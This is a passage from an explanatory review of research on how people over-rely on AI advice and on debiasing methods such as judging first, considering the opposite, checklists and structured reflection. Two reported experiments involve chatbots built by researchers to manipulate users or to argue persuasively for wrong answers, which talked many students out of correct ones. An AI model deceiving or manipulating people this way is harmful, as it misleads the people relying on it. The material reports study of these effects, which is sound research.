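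Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 participants talked to a chatbot that sometimes behaved manipulatively. Separate software warned four of the five groups about this behaviour. Requiring a written response to the warning brought no detectable improvement over the warning alone. Writing a response is a different kind of forcing from judging the case first, but the result suggests that making people do something extra is not enough in itself.

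*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of judgement first. In one of its three preregistered experiments, 86 people decided whether each of 120 pairs of faces showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict shown beside the faces, and 40 with judgement first, where they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer and could then change that answer. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

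People did better with either form of AI help than without it. The two forms of help did not differ detectably in overall accuracy, but they produced different errors. The researchers give these as shares of all decisions, and dividing by the share of pairs on which the AI was wrong or right turns them into the measures used here:

| | AI's verdict shown with the faces | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
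| Over-reliance (of wrong verdicts) | 28% | 38% |
| Under-reliance (of right verdicts) | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Correct decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people judged the case first, they agreed more often with the AI's wrong verdicts, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also agreed more often with its right ones. The standard formulas give a d′ of about 2.0 for judgement first and 2.1 for the ordinary display, so people told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well in both conditions. The criterion was −0.70 for judgement first and −0.49 for the ordinary display, which means people were more inclined to accept the AI's verdict when they had judged the case first.

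People's first answers explain why. On 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people had independently made the same mistake, so no verdict appeared and nobody asked them to look again. On the other 74.4%, their first answer was right, but they switched to the AI's answer 16% of the time after seeing it contradict them. In total, their final answer was wrong on 38% of the pairs that the AI got wrong.

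The same figures suggest that there was hardly any anchoring to remove. People made the AI's mistake 25.6% of the time when they had not seen its wrong verdict, and 28% of the time when they saw it from the start. Some pairs of faces probably mislead both people and software. In the formula's terms, the errors were correlated, and judging first cannot correct an error that the person and the AI both make. There were only three wrong verdicts per person in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the researchers did find that accuracy on these pairs was statistically significantly lower when people judged first.

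According to the paper's abstract, however, delaying or withholding advice could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the judgement-first experiment, this holds only for verdicts that people saw. They saw a verdict only when it contradicted their own judgement, and anyone will accept such verdicts less often than verdicts in general.

The trade-off described in the abstract does appear in another of the experiments, where 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict. They did so on only 26.5% of the pairs. Compared with people who were always shown the verdict, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement could be chance. Overall accuracy was about the same. When people asked for the verdict, they usually followed it, right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. If so, an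 on-demand button protects people from wrong advice mainly when they already feel sure of the answer.

These results need not contradict the meal experiment. The simulated AI in that experiment was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and most people using the ordinary designs repeated its mistakes, even though they could have spotted them by looking at the plate. The face-matching AI was wrong on 7.5% of pairs, many of them hard for anyone. Judging the case first can help most when people do the task well alone but are misled by the AI's answer. An organisation could check whether this applies to its reviewers by having them judge a sample of cases without the AI and comparing their error rate with the usual one. Which procedure is better would still depend on how serious each of the two kinds of error is.

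### Evidence from medical experts

Professionals might behave differently, since they have more knowledge to put into a first answer and perhaps more pride in it. Fogliato and colleagues studied the order of human and AI judgements in clinical imaging in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Kokje and colleagues cite that paper for the view that when people receive advice may affect how they weigh it.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. The physicians read the patient's heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions, using any source except a language model. After each answer, they got help from GPT-4 and could revise. For two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response, and for the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever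 they wanted.

The average score rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient with the same script. Much of the gain came from the first question, about what to do with the patient. Initially, most preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days, and only 12% chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

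So these physicians were quite willing to change their first answer. The study does not show that answering first helped them, because no group saw GPT-4's advice before answering. It also used only one case, and its net scores could hide some changes from right answers to wrong ones. Goh and colleagues mention that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test for the same case. Physicians who revised so readily might have followed that advice too, or taken it as support for the mistake most of them had already made.

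*Stuck on Suggestions* also compares experts' answers before and after AI help. In its pathology experiment, 28 experts made estimates unaided, then made them with AI help two weeks later, a gap meant to let them forget the images. In about 7% of the assisted judgements, wrong advice overturned an answer that had been correct. Because the experts had no fresh first answer to defend, this result is better evidence of what can happen when reviewers don't judge the case first than when they do.

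In that experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final figure as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts under time pressure gave up correct judgements no more often, but when they did, their estimates ended up further from the truth. The paper treats the AI's influence as anchoring, but some of it may have been sensible, because two equally good and independent estimates should get about equal weight. Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

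Time pressure makes it hard for reviewers to judge every slide before seeing the AI's figure. This is hardest in busy laboratories, which also have the most reason to worry that the figure will influence their reviewers.

### Do people cling to a wrong first answer?

A reviewer who has already committed to an answer might defend it against correct advice. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and assessments from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the AI's recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

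Reviewers who judge a case first can have good reason to trust the AI more when it agrees with them. Suppose a clerk is right on 70% of invoices, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 66 invoices in 100 and are right on 63 of those, or 95%. When they disagree, the AI is right only 79% of the time. Sticking with a first answer is an error only if the clerk does it more often, or in different cases, than the evidence justifies.

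By that standard, there was some clinging in the face-matching experiment. When the AI correctly contradicted people, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their right answer 84% of the time. They could evidently tell the two situations apart to some degree, but the kept mistakes were costly. Out of every 1,000 decisions in the judgement-first condition, about 68 were wrong:

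- in 40, people stuck to a wrong answer after the AI had contradicted it correctly;
- in 19, people and the AI had made the same mistake;
- in 9, people gave up a right answer because the AI was wrong.

Rejecting correct advice caused more than four times as many errors as accepting wrong advice. Answering before seeing the AI's verdict doesn't seem to be the reason, because people rejected correct verdicts even more often, in about 56 of every 1,000 decisions, when the verdict was on the screen from the start. They may instead have been too confident in their own ability to judge faces.

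Agreement with the AI can also do harm. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages. They aligned more closely with AI advice when it mirrored their own mistaken estimate, though time pressure seemed to weaken this effect. A reviewer who writes down a wrong answer and then sees the AI give the same one has what looks like independent confirmation. But the agreement is weak evidence if the same feature of the case misled both, because their errors are then not independent.

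### Does a confident first answer protect people?

The opposite worry is that people give up even answers they feel sure of. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, rating their confidence in each answer. They then got advice on five questions and answered those again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, true or false.

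The third experiment, with 420 students, is the hardest test of whether answering first helps. On the first four of five questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. For the last, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. Half chatted with the assistant for up to five minutes, and the rest saw only a one-line message identifying one answer as correct.

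The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer on the last question:

| | Assistant had been right so far | Assistant had been wrong so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, students told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Chat, students not told | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, students told | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, students not told | 19% | 16% |

Reviewers at work often aren't told the correct answers, and neither were some of the students. After a short chat with the assistant, between a third and a half of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The assistant's track record had no detectable effect on them, but it had a large effect on students who learned the correct answers as they went.

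An AI that makes an unintentional mistake doesn't usually try to persuade the reviewer to accept it, so the chat results probably overstate the danger in ordinary reviewing. A one-line message is closer to a bare verdict on a screen, and it swayed fewer than one in five students when they had no feedback. Outputs with a fluent rationale may sway people more than a one-line message but less than a chat. The students also had no financial incentive to answer correctly.

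Because everyone answered first, Jones and colleagues can't say how many people, possibly more, would have accepted the wrong answer if they had seen it at the start. Their experiment does show that recording an answer, even a confident one, doesn't reliably protect people from changing it when the AI gives arguments against it.

People who were more confident in their own answer were better at judging when to switch to the assistant's. The researchers pooled suitable trials with language models from all four experiments to estimate how often people would switch at different levels of confidence. At 50% confidence, 82% of those who had been right and 83% of those who had been wrong would switch, so switching was unrelated to whether they had been right. At 90% confidence, the estimates were 60% and 77%. Confident people were harder to talk out of a correct answer, but they remained fairly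 open to correction when they were wrong.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, which the researchers had chosen partly because people tend to get them wrong. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were incorrect, so asking reviewers how sure they were and telling them to keep their confident answers would have preserved nearly as many mistakes as correct answers. This approach might do better in routine work where reviewers have learned from feedback how reliable their own judgement is.

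### Do people who enjoy thinking gain more?

If answering before seeing the AI's output helps by making people think, it may help most those who like thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questionnaire items and split their participants at the median. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
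|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: followed the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the AI's ingredient | 50% | 37% |
| High need for cognition: fully correct answer | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: fully correct answer | 3% | 6% |

The paper concludes that forcing designs mostly benefited people high in need for cognition, and warns that such designs could widen the gap between them and people low in it. The evidence is mixed. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient, with accuracy gains of 21 and 17 percentage points. The gap appears in fully correct answers, where the high group gained 9 points and the low group 3, and only the high group's gain was statistically significant. But the researchers didn't test the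 difference between the groups, and with standard errors of about 2 points on each figure, a 6-point difference could well be due to chance.

The table also shows that, with the ordinary designs, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice more often than people low in it. This complicates the idea that people who dislike effort are the ones who over-rely. People low in need for cognition made more mistakes of their own rather than spotting more of the AI's errors. They picked an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's choice 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group. Someone who answers haphazardly will have a low rate of over-reliance, which is another reason not to judge people or interventions by that rate alone.

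People with a high need for cognition also trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary designs (3.56 against 3.89 on the five-point scale) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75). People with a low need for cognition rated the two kinds of design about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might help this group, who would not mind it.

The mental health experiment by Vejandla and colleagues offers little support for that idea. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the three forcing interventions failed, most markedly among participants low in need for cognition.

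People with a higher need for cognition seem somewhat better at keeping their answers under pressure. Across the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in this trait was associated with the assistant persuading people 3.9 percentage points less often. The link was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, but the trait also predicted smaller shifts in confidence, and that result held up after the correction. Self-reported knowledge of physics, logic or probability did not predict greater resistance in any of the three subjects.

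## Does asking people to consider the opposite reduce bias?

Asking people why they might be wrong can reduce overconfidence and anchoring, but most of the original experiments were small, and later tests have had mixed results. The question may also push people's judgements the other way even when they didn't need correcting. None of these experiments involved AI, but the idea that reviewers should ask how an output could be wrong comes from them.

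### Why contrary reasons might help

People who have settled on an answer tend to look for evidence that supports it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, divide a judgement into two stages. People search their memory until they choose an answer, then review the evidence to decide how sure they are. They favour supporting evidence at both stages. One quiz question in the paper was whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Someone who leans towards Rome might remember a painting of Romans carrying off Sabine women and feel certain, without ever looking for anything that points to India. Trying harder won't help much if people only do more of the same search, but asking them for a contrary reason directs them to evidence they would otherwise skip.

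*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) explains anchoring in a similar way. To decide whether a car is worth more or less than 5,000 marks, people consider whether it might be worth exactly that, which brings to mind facts that fit the figure. They then recall those facts most easily when they estimate the price themselves. Listing facts that don't fit the figure should partly offset this effect.

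### Reasons against one's own answer

In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, 68 volunteers answered ten two-option general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%. For ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option, taking about three minutes a question.

Without the reasons, they were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the reasons, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, so their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points. More of the reduction came from better answers than from lower confidence, although the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance.

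Three minutes a question would be too slow for most reviewing, but the second experiment tested a much shorter exercise. In it, 200 people first answered 30 questions normally. They then answered 30 more, and before stating their confidence in each answer, they wrote either one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between people's confidence and the share of their answers that were right, so 0 is perfect.

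| What people wrote | Overconfidence: without → with reasons | Calibration error: without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The only statistically significant change was the lower calibration error among people who wrote a reason against their answer. Koriat and colleagues concluded that contrary reasons are what matters, and were puzzled that asking for one reason for and one against didn't work. But calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups, so the experiment gives little reason to think one instruction is better than the other.

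It does show that people find contrary reasons hard to produce. Of the 66 people asked to write a reason against each answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. The figures above exclude these 11, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included.

Reviewers need to know which answers to doubt, and the results on this are less encouraging. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the strength of their first reason for it (a correlation of 0.66), but not with the strength of their first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still rely on the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be most sure of. A separate measure of how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but this could also be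 chance.

### Considering the opposite or trying to be fair

The phrase "consider the opposite" comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which reports two experiments with 150 participants in total. The first examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept findings that support their view and find fault with the rest. The second examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

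This fits Koriat and colleagues' explanation. People who are trying to be fair probably think they already are, and the instruction doesn't tell them what to do differently. Koriat and colleagues describe a similar contrast in earlier research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but having them write a short explanation of how a different outcome could have come about reduced it greatly.

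### The price of a used car

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the idea on experts at work. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel with a dent to 60 mechanics and dealers, one at a time, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He gave the mileage and told half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half about 5,000 marks. Each expert said whether this was too high or too low, then estimated the car's value with the car in front of him. Before the estimate, half of the experts also heard that a friend of the experimenter had called the price too high (or too low), and were asked for reasons against that price.

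| Price the experimenter suggested | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate after arguing against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the two | 1,043 | 347 |

The gap shrank by two-thirds, or 696 marks. This figure is very uncertain because each group had only 15 experts. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 1,370 marks, so the true reduction could be trivial or larger than the original gap.

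The question also told the experts that a friend disagreed with the suggested price, and in which direction. The comparison group wasn't told this. Some experts may have given weight to the friend's opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues consider a related possibility, that the question freed experts to disagree with a customer when they would otherwise have agreed out of politeness. They point out that the question also raised estimates after the low price, when politeness shouldn't have kept anyone from giving a higher estimate. But the friend objected to both prices, so this doesn't rule out the friend's influence.

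It is also uncertain whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought the car would sell to a dealer for 3,300 marks and cost 4,500 to buy from one. The question brought both average estimates closer to 3,300 marks. But it moved the average estimate that followed the 5,000-mark suggestion further from 4,500, because that average was already below 4,500 and fell by 433 marks.

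### Removing a bias or adding an opposite one

A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues, with 31 students, varied the arguments independently of the anchor. The students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl, then German chancellor, would win the next election, and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be his opponents' candidate. Before each estimate, they said whether the chance was above or below a supposedly random anchor of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none.

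Both the anchors and the arguments moved the estimates, but the arguments did not detectably reduce the anchors' effect. When students listed no arguments, their estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the 80% anchor than after the 20% anchor. This gap was 0.77 when they all argued that the event would happen and 0.41 when they all argued that it would not, but the differences among the three gaps could easily be due to chance.

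The arguments therefore seem to have had an effect separate from the anchor's. Arguing against an anchor can partly cancel its effect, as presumably happened with the car, but it can also go too far. Students who argued against an 80% anchor ended up 0.26 below the average, while those who argued against a 20% anchor ended up 0.12 above it. Both groups overshot, but each had only about ten students, so the exact amounts mean little.

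Considering the opposite may also distort a first judgement that was accurate, as Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note. This risk matters most when first judgements are usually right, as they would be when a reviewer accepts a good AI's output. The question could still help if people found strong objections to wrong judgements and only weak ones to right judgements, and weighed them accordingly. The correlations in the quiz experiment are a reason to doubt that people do this reliably.

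### When asking for many reasons backfires

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that asking people for many contrary reasons can be less effective than asking for a few. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In the first experiment, with 56 students, some learned that one side had won, listed two or ten ways the other side could have won, and estimated the chance of that outcome. The average estimate was 45% among those who listed two ways and 24% among those who listed ten.

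A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that learned the outcome but listed nothing. Students who knew the outcome had to estimate how likely they would have thought it was before they learned it.

| What students knew and did | Estimated chance of the stated side winning |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed two alternatives | 54% |
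| Knew it, tried to list ten | 68% |

Students who knew how the war had ended rated that outcome 10 points more likely than those who didn't, and trying to list ten alternatives doubled this hindsight bias. Listing two did not significantly reduce it. Sanna and colleagues attribute the increase to how hard it felt to list ten. The median difficulty rating was 6 out of 7 for ten thoughts and 3 for two. Students who struggled to think of other ways the war could have ended may have concluded that there weren't many.

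Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect. In a classic 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues, people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, apparently because recalling 12 was hard.

There are serious reasons to be cautious about the backfire experiments. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after another researcher reported odd statistical patterns in his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that journals have retracted eight of his papers, including one on feelings of ease in judgements of the past, a subject very close to that of the 2002 paper. The 2002 paper was not retracted. In *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a highly critical post on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Uli Schimmack examined nine ease-of-retrieval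 results from Sanna's unretracted papers. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, far above what is usual in this literature, and Schimmack found no credible replications of them. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of the 2002 paper, replied that he had no reason to think the pattern would fail to replicate, since many other studies agree with it. He also said that Sanna had run the experiments without him present.

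The wider literature on ease of retrieval doesn't settle this question. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies and found a medium-sized average effect, which publication bias had inflated by up to a third. How easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so other processes must be involved. For instance, people who list many reasons may run out of good ones and be put off by the weak ones at the end.

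Two direct replications of the assertiveness study have failed. One used a large, nationally representative American sample and was the only failure among 12 replications in the same project, according to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). The other, with 661 participants, appeared in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021). That paper's three experiments on eyewitnesses' confidence also found no effect, even though participants generally found it harder to recall more. If the feeling of difficulty has so little influence on judgement, it is hard to see how it could double a bias.

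### How many reasons to ask for

Asking for one or two reasons is sensible even if the backfire turns out to be much weaker than the 2002 experiments suggest, because it is quicker and ten reasons have no demonstrated advantage over two. In the quiz experiments, the longer exercise reduced overconfidence by 6.3 points, compared with 2.2 for a single contrary reason, but people doing the longer exercise wrote only about three reasons per question, counting those on both sides.

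Asking for a small number of objections also makes any difficulty in finding them more informative. Someone who looks honestly for an objection and can't find one is right to become more confident. Suppose that a wrong answer typically has three faults a person could find, and a right answer has at most one thing that looks like a fault. Finding two objections will then be easy when the answer is wrong and hard when it is right, so the person can use the difficulty to judge the answer. Finding ten will be hard in both cases, which could make people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, or lead them to pad the list with objections they don't believe.

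For the same reason, a form should probably let people answer that they looked for an objection and found none. This option makes it easier to skip the search, but if the form requires an objection even when the answer is sound, some people will invent one and act on it.

### How well have these findings replicated?

The evidence for anchoring is strong. A 2024 replication by Röseler and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found robust anchoring effects, consistent with other recent replications. Neither a high need for cognition nor a warning about anchors detectably changed the effect. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues also reproduced two earlier anchoring experiments with public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, though the size of the effect differed from the originals.

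Some of the more unusual claims about anchoring have failed to replicate. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (2021), Röseler, Schütz and colleagues report two large, preregistered replications in which numbers had no effect on people's estimates when flashed too briefly to notice. This doesn't suggest that people reviewing an AI's output are safe from anchoring, because they can see the output.

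Considering the opposite has been tested much less than the bias it is meant to reduce. The car experiment needs a direct replication, but none seems to have been published. If the true reduction were half as large as the one reported, an experiment of that size would detect it only about one time in six. Small experiments that do reach statistical significance therefore tend to overestimate the effect, and significant results are more likely to be published.

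The best support comes from the same British study, *Designing to Debias* (2020), which also tested a brief consider-the-opposite exercise. It had 1,221 participants, about 20 times as many as the car experiment. Nagtegaal and colleagues found that the exercise reduced anchoring, and they describe it as cheap and undemanding. This conceptual replication is arguably more useful than an exact repeat because participants made judgements about public management. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depended on the context. The study was also a survey, so participants were not making real decisions, and the researchers say the next step is to test the technique in real settings.

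In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tested whether considering the opposite reduces overconfidence in professionals. They asked lawyers how likely they were to achieve their goals in their own cases, and some first had to give reasons why they might not. Giving reasons did not make their confidence any more realistic. One possible explanation is that a lawyer preparing for trial has presumably gone over the weaknesses of the case many times, and may already have decided that they don't matter, whereas students answering trivia questions have rarely thought about the case against their answer.

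## Do checklists and reflection prompts reduce doctors' diagnostic errors?

Checklists and reflection prompts reduce doctors' diagnostic errors slightly, on average, and nearly all the evidence comes from written cases or simulations. Telling doctors to slow down or beware of bias has mostly made no measurable difference. Prompts that ask them to re-examine the patient's findings have done better in several experiments, but direct comparisons between prompts don't confirm that re-examining the findings is why they worked.

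### Where the idea came from

The forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested on AI users come from the work of Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician. Croskerry listed 32 biases that can affect a diagnosis (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*). He proposed teaching doctors to notice when a bias was likely and to take a deliberate step against it, which he called a cognitive forcing strategy. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an x-ray may stop looking and miss a second, so the strategy is a rule to search again after finding the first.

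These strategies take several forms. A diagnostic time-out is a pause before the doctor settles on an answer, often with the question "What else could this be?" Mnemonics combine several questions. TWED, for example, stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors, according to *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review. Structured reflection takes longer, because the doctor lists the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. Speakers at a 2025 conference for internists recommended a shorter version in which the doctor asks what fits, what doesn't fit and what's missing, according to *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (I.M. Matters, 2025).

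### A mnemonic that doctors liked

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a mnemonic called SLOW in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. The S stands for "sure?", the L for "look", "lacking" and "link", the O for "opposite" and the W for "worst-case scenario". The "opposite" step is based partly on the used-car experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues.

Doctors and a few medical students solved ten short cases online, each written to trigger a particular bias. The software randomly assigned them to work with or without SLOW. The SLOW group got a brief introduction and had to complete an on-screen checklist after every case. They got an average of 2.8 cases right (a 72% error rate), and the control group got 3.1 right (69%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more.

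O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants and recruited 300, but about three-quarters of them dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 74 in the tables (76 in the text). Even with so few participants, the confidence interval excludes the 10-percentage-point gain the researchers had hoped for, or one more correct diagnosis in every ten cases. It doesn't exclude a gain half that size. The heavy dropout could also have left two groups that were no longer comparable.

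Participants may also have clicked through the checklist without thinking. Those who had it took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while solving the cases, most of them with SLOW. They liked the tool, and the researchers thought it led to safer plans for the patient. These favorable impressions contrast with the trial's results, which suggests that prompts shouldn't be judged by how useful they feel.

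### Teaching students to spot biases

Croskerry originally proposed training people rather than putting a question on a screen. Sherbino and colleagues gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases, with practice cases and feedback. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead. More than three weeks later, both groups took an exam that included six test cases.

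Two cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss. In the trained group, 52% of students looked for it, compared with 48% in the control group, and roughly half of those who looked found it in each group. Two more cases had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one, and 45% of each group got these right. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the interval for that last comparison would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the seminar.

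The other two cases had only one diagnosis each, to test whether training made students search too much. In these, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second diagnosis that didn't exist. Both groups were more likely to report a nonexistent second diagnosis than to look for a real one. Students needed to get better at telling the two kinds of case apart, and a general habit of searching again could not give them that skill.

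Sherbino and colleagues gave the seminar to students in the first eight teaching rotations and not to those in the next three, rather than assigning students at random. The trained students also identified the one real diagnosis in the false-alarm cases more often (77% against 55%), so they may have been stronger to begin with. If so, the lack of benefit elsewhere would be stronger evidence against the seminar.

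Other training has had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about biases and debiasing made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The cases tested the same errors the training had covered.

### Structured reflection

Structured reflection has the strongest record of these methods. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, set out the usual procedure, which they helped to develop:

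1. Read the case and quickly write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings one would expect if it were true but that are absent.
3. List alternative diagnoses and analyse each in the same way.
4. Decide on a final diagnosis.

The third list in step 2 is easy to overlook because absent findings don't stand out on the page. A doctor has to work out what the diagnosis predicts before noticing that a finding is missing.

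In an early test, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) had 42 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Brazil diagnose 16 cases, some by quick recognition and some by reflection. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection improved diagnosis of complex cases by close to 40% or more in this and a second experiment. It helped little on simple cases, most of which residents got right without it.

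A better-known experiment, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), tested 36 medical residents in Rotterdam. They first judged the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but had different causes, and the residents then diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The table shows average scores out of 4, with 95% confidence intervals.

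| | Quick diagnosis | After structured reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 (1.55–2.51) | 2.31 (1.89–2.73) |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 (1.15–1.96) | 2.03 (1.49–2.57) |

After reflection, scores rose by 7 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second, and the overall improvement was statistically significant. But every resident reflected, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the case twice. The study also did not measure the downside of taking extra time, as Pauker and Wong pointed out in an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010).

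The bias was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Second-year residents did worse on the cases that resembled earlier ones, while first-year residents did better on them. Researchers later used the same method with 117 residents and detected no bias from the earlier cases.

A trial with a comparison group supports reflection more clearly. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), 61 Brazilian medical students diagnosed skin conditions. After a first diagnosis, some reflected on the case and the others did an unrelated task to fill the time. Final accuracy was 49.7% with reflection and 38.4% without. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 4 to 18 points. Reflection did not detectably improve the match between students' confidence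 and their accuracy.

However, in the largest of these experiments, which tested 186 medical students, neither a short nor a long version of guided reflection improved accuracy over first impressions (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). This contrasts with an earlier review led by Lambe, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, which found guided reflection to be the most consistently successful approach.

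### Is it the specific findings that matter?

Mamede and Schmidt think these results conflict because the studies asked people to do different things. In their view, an instruction such as "be careful" leaves the first diagnosis unchanged, but a doctor who has to check particular findings may notice something overlooked or see that a familiar finding means something else.

Several results in Mamede and Schmidt's review fit this. In one experiment, doctors who rechecked their readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) improved only if they had a checklist of features to look at. In another, doctors examined a heart and lung simulator and then went through a checklist, which helped only those who could examine the simulator again. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of trials from a US government health agency, lists their accuracy as 46% before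 the checklist and 51% after. The review also describes a study of medical students by Shimizu and colleagues, in which a checklist about the illness improved diagnoses of complex cases but a checklist about the student's own reasoning did not.

A simpler explanation for some of the difference, which Mamede and Schmidt also consider, is that doctors may ignore a general invitation to think again. When Monteiro and colleagues let doctors choose whether to revise their diagnoses, they revised only 8%, although about 40% were wrong. They tended to revise their weaker diagnoses, which had initially averaged 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.20 for all diagnoses. Revision raised the 0.64 to 0.90, but because so few diagnoses were revised, the overall average rose only from 1.20 to 1.22. A detailed procedure might work mainly because people can't skip it.

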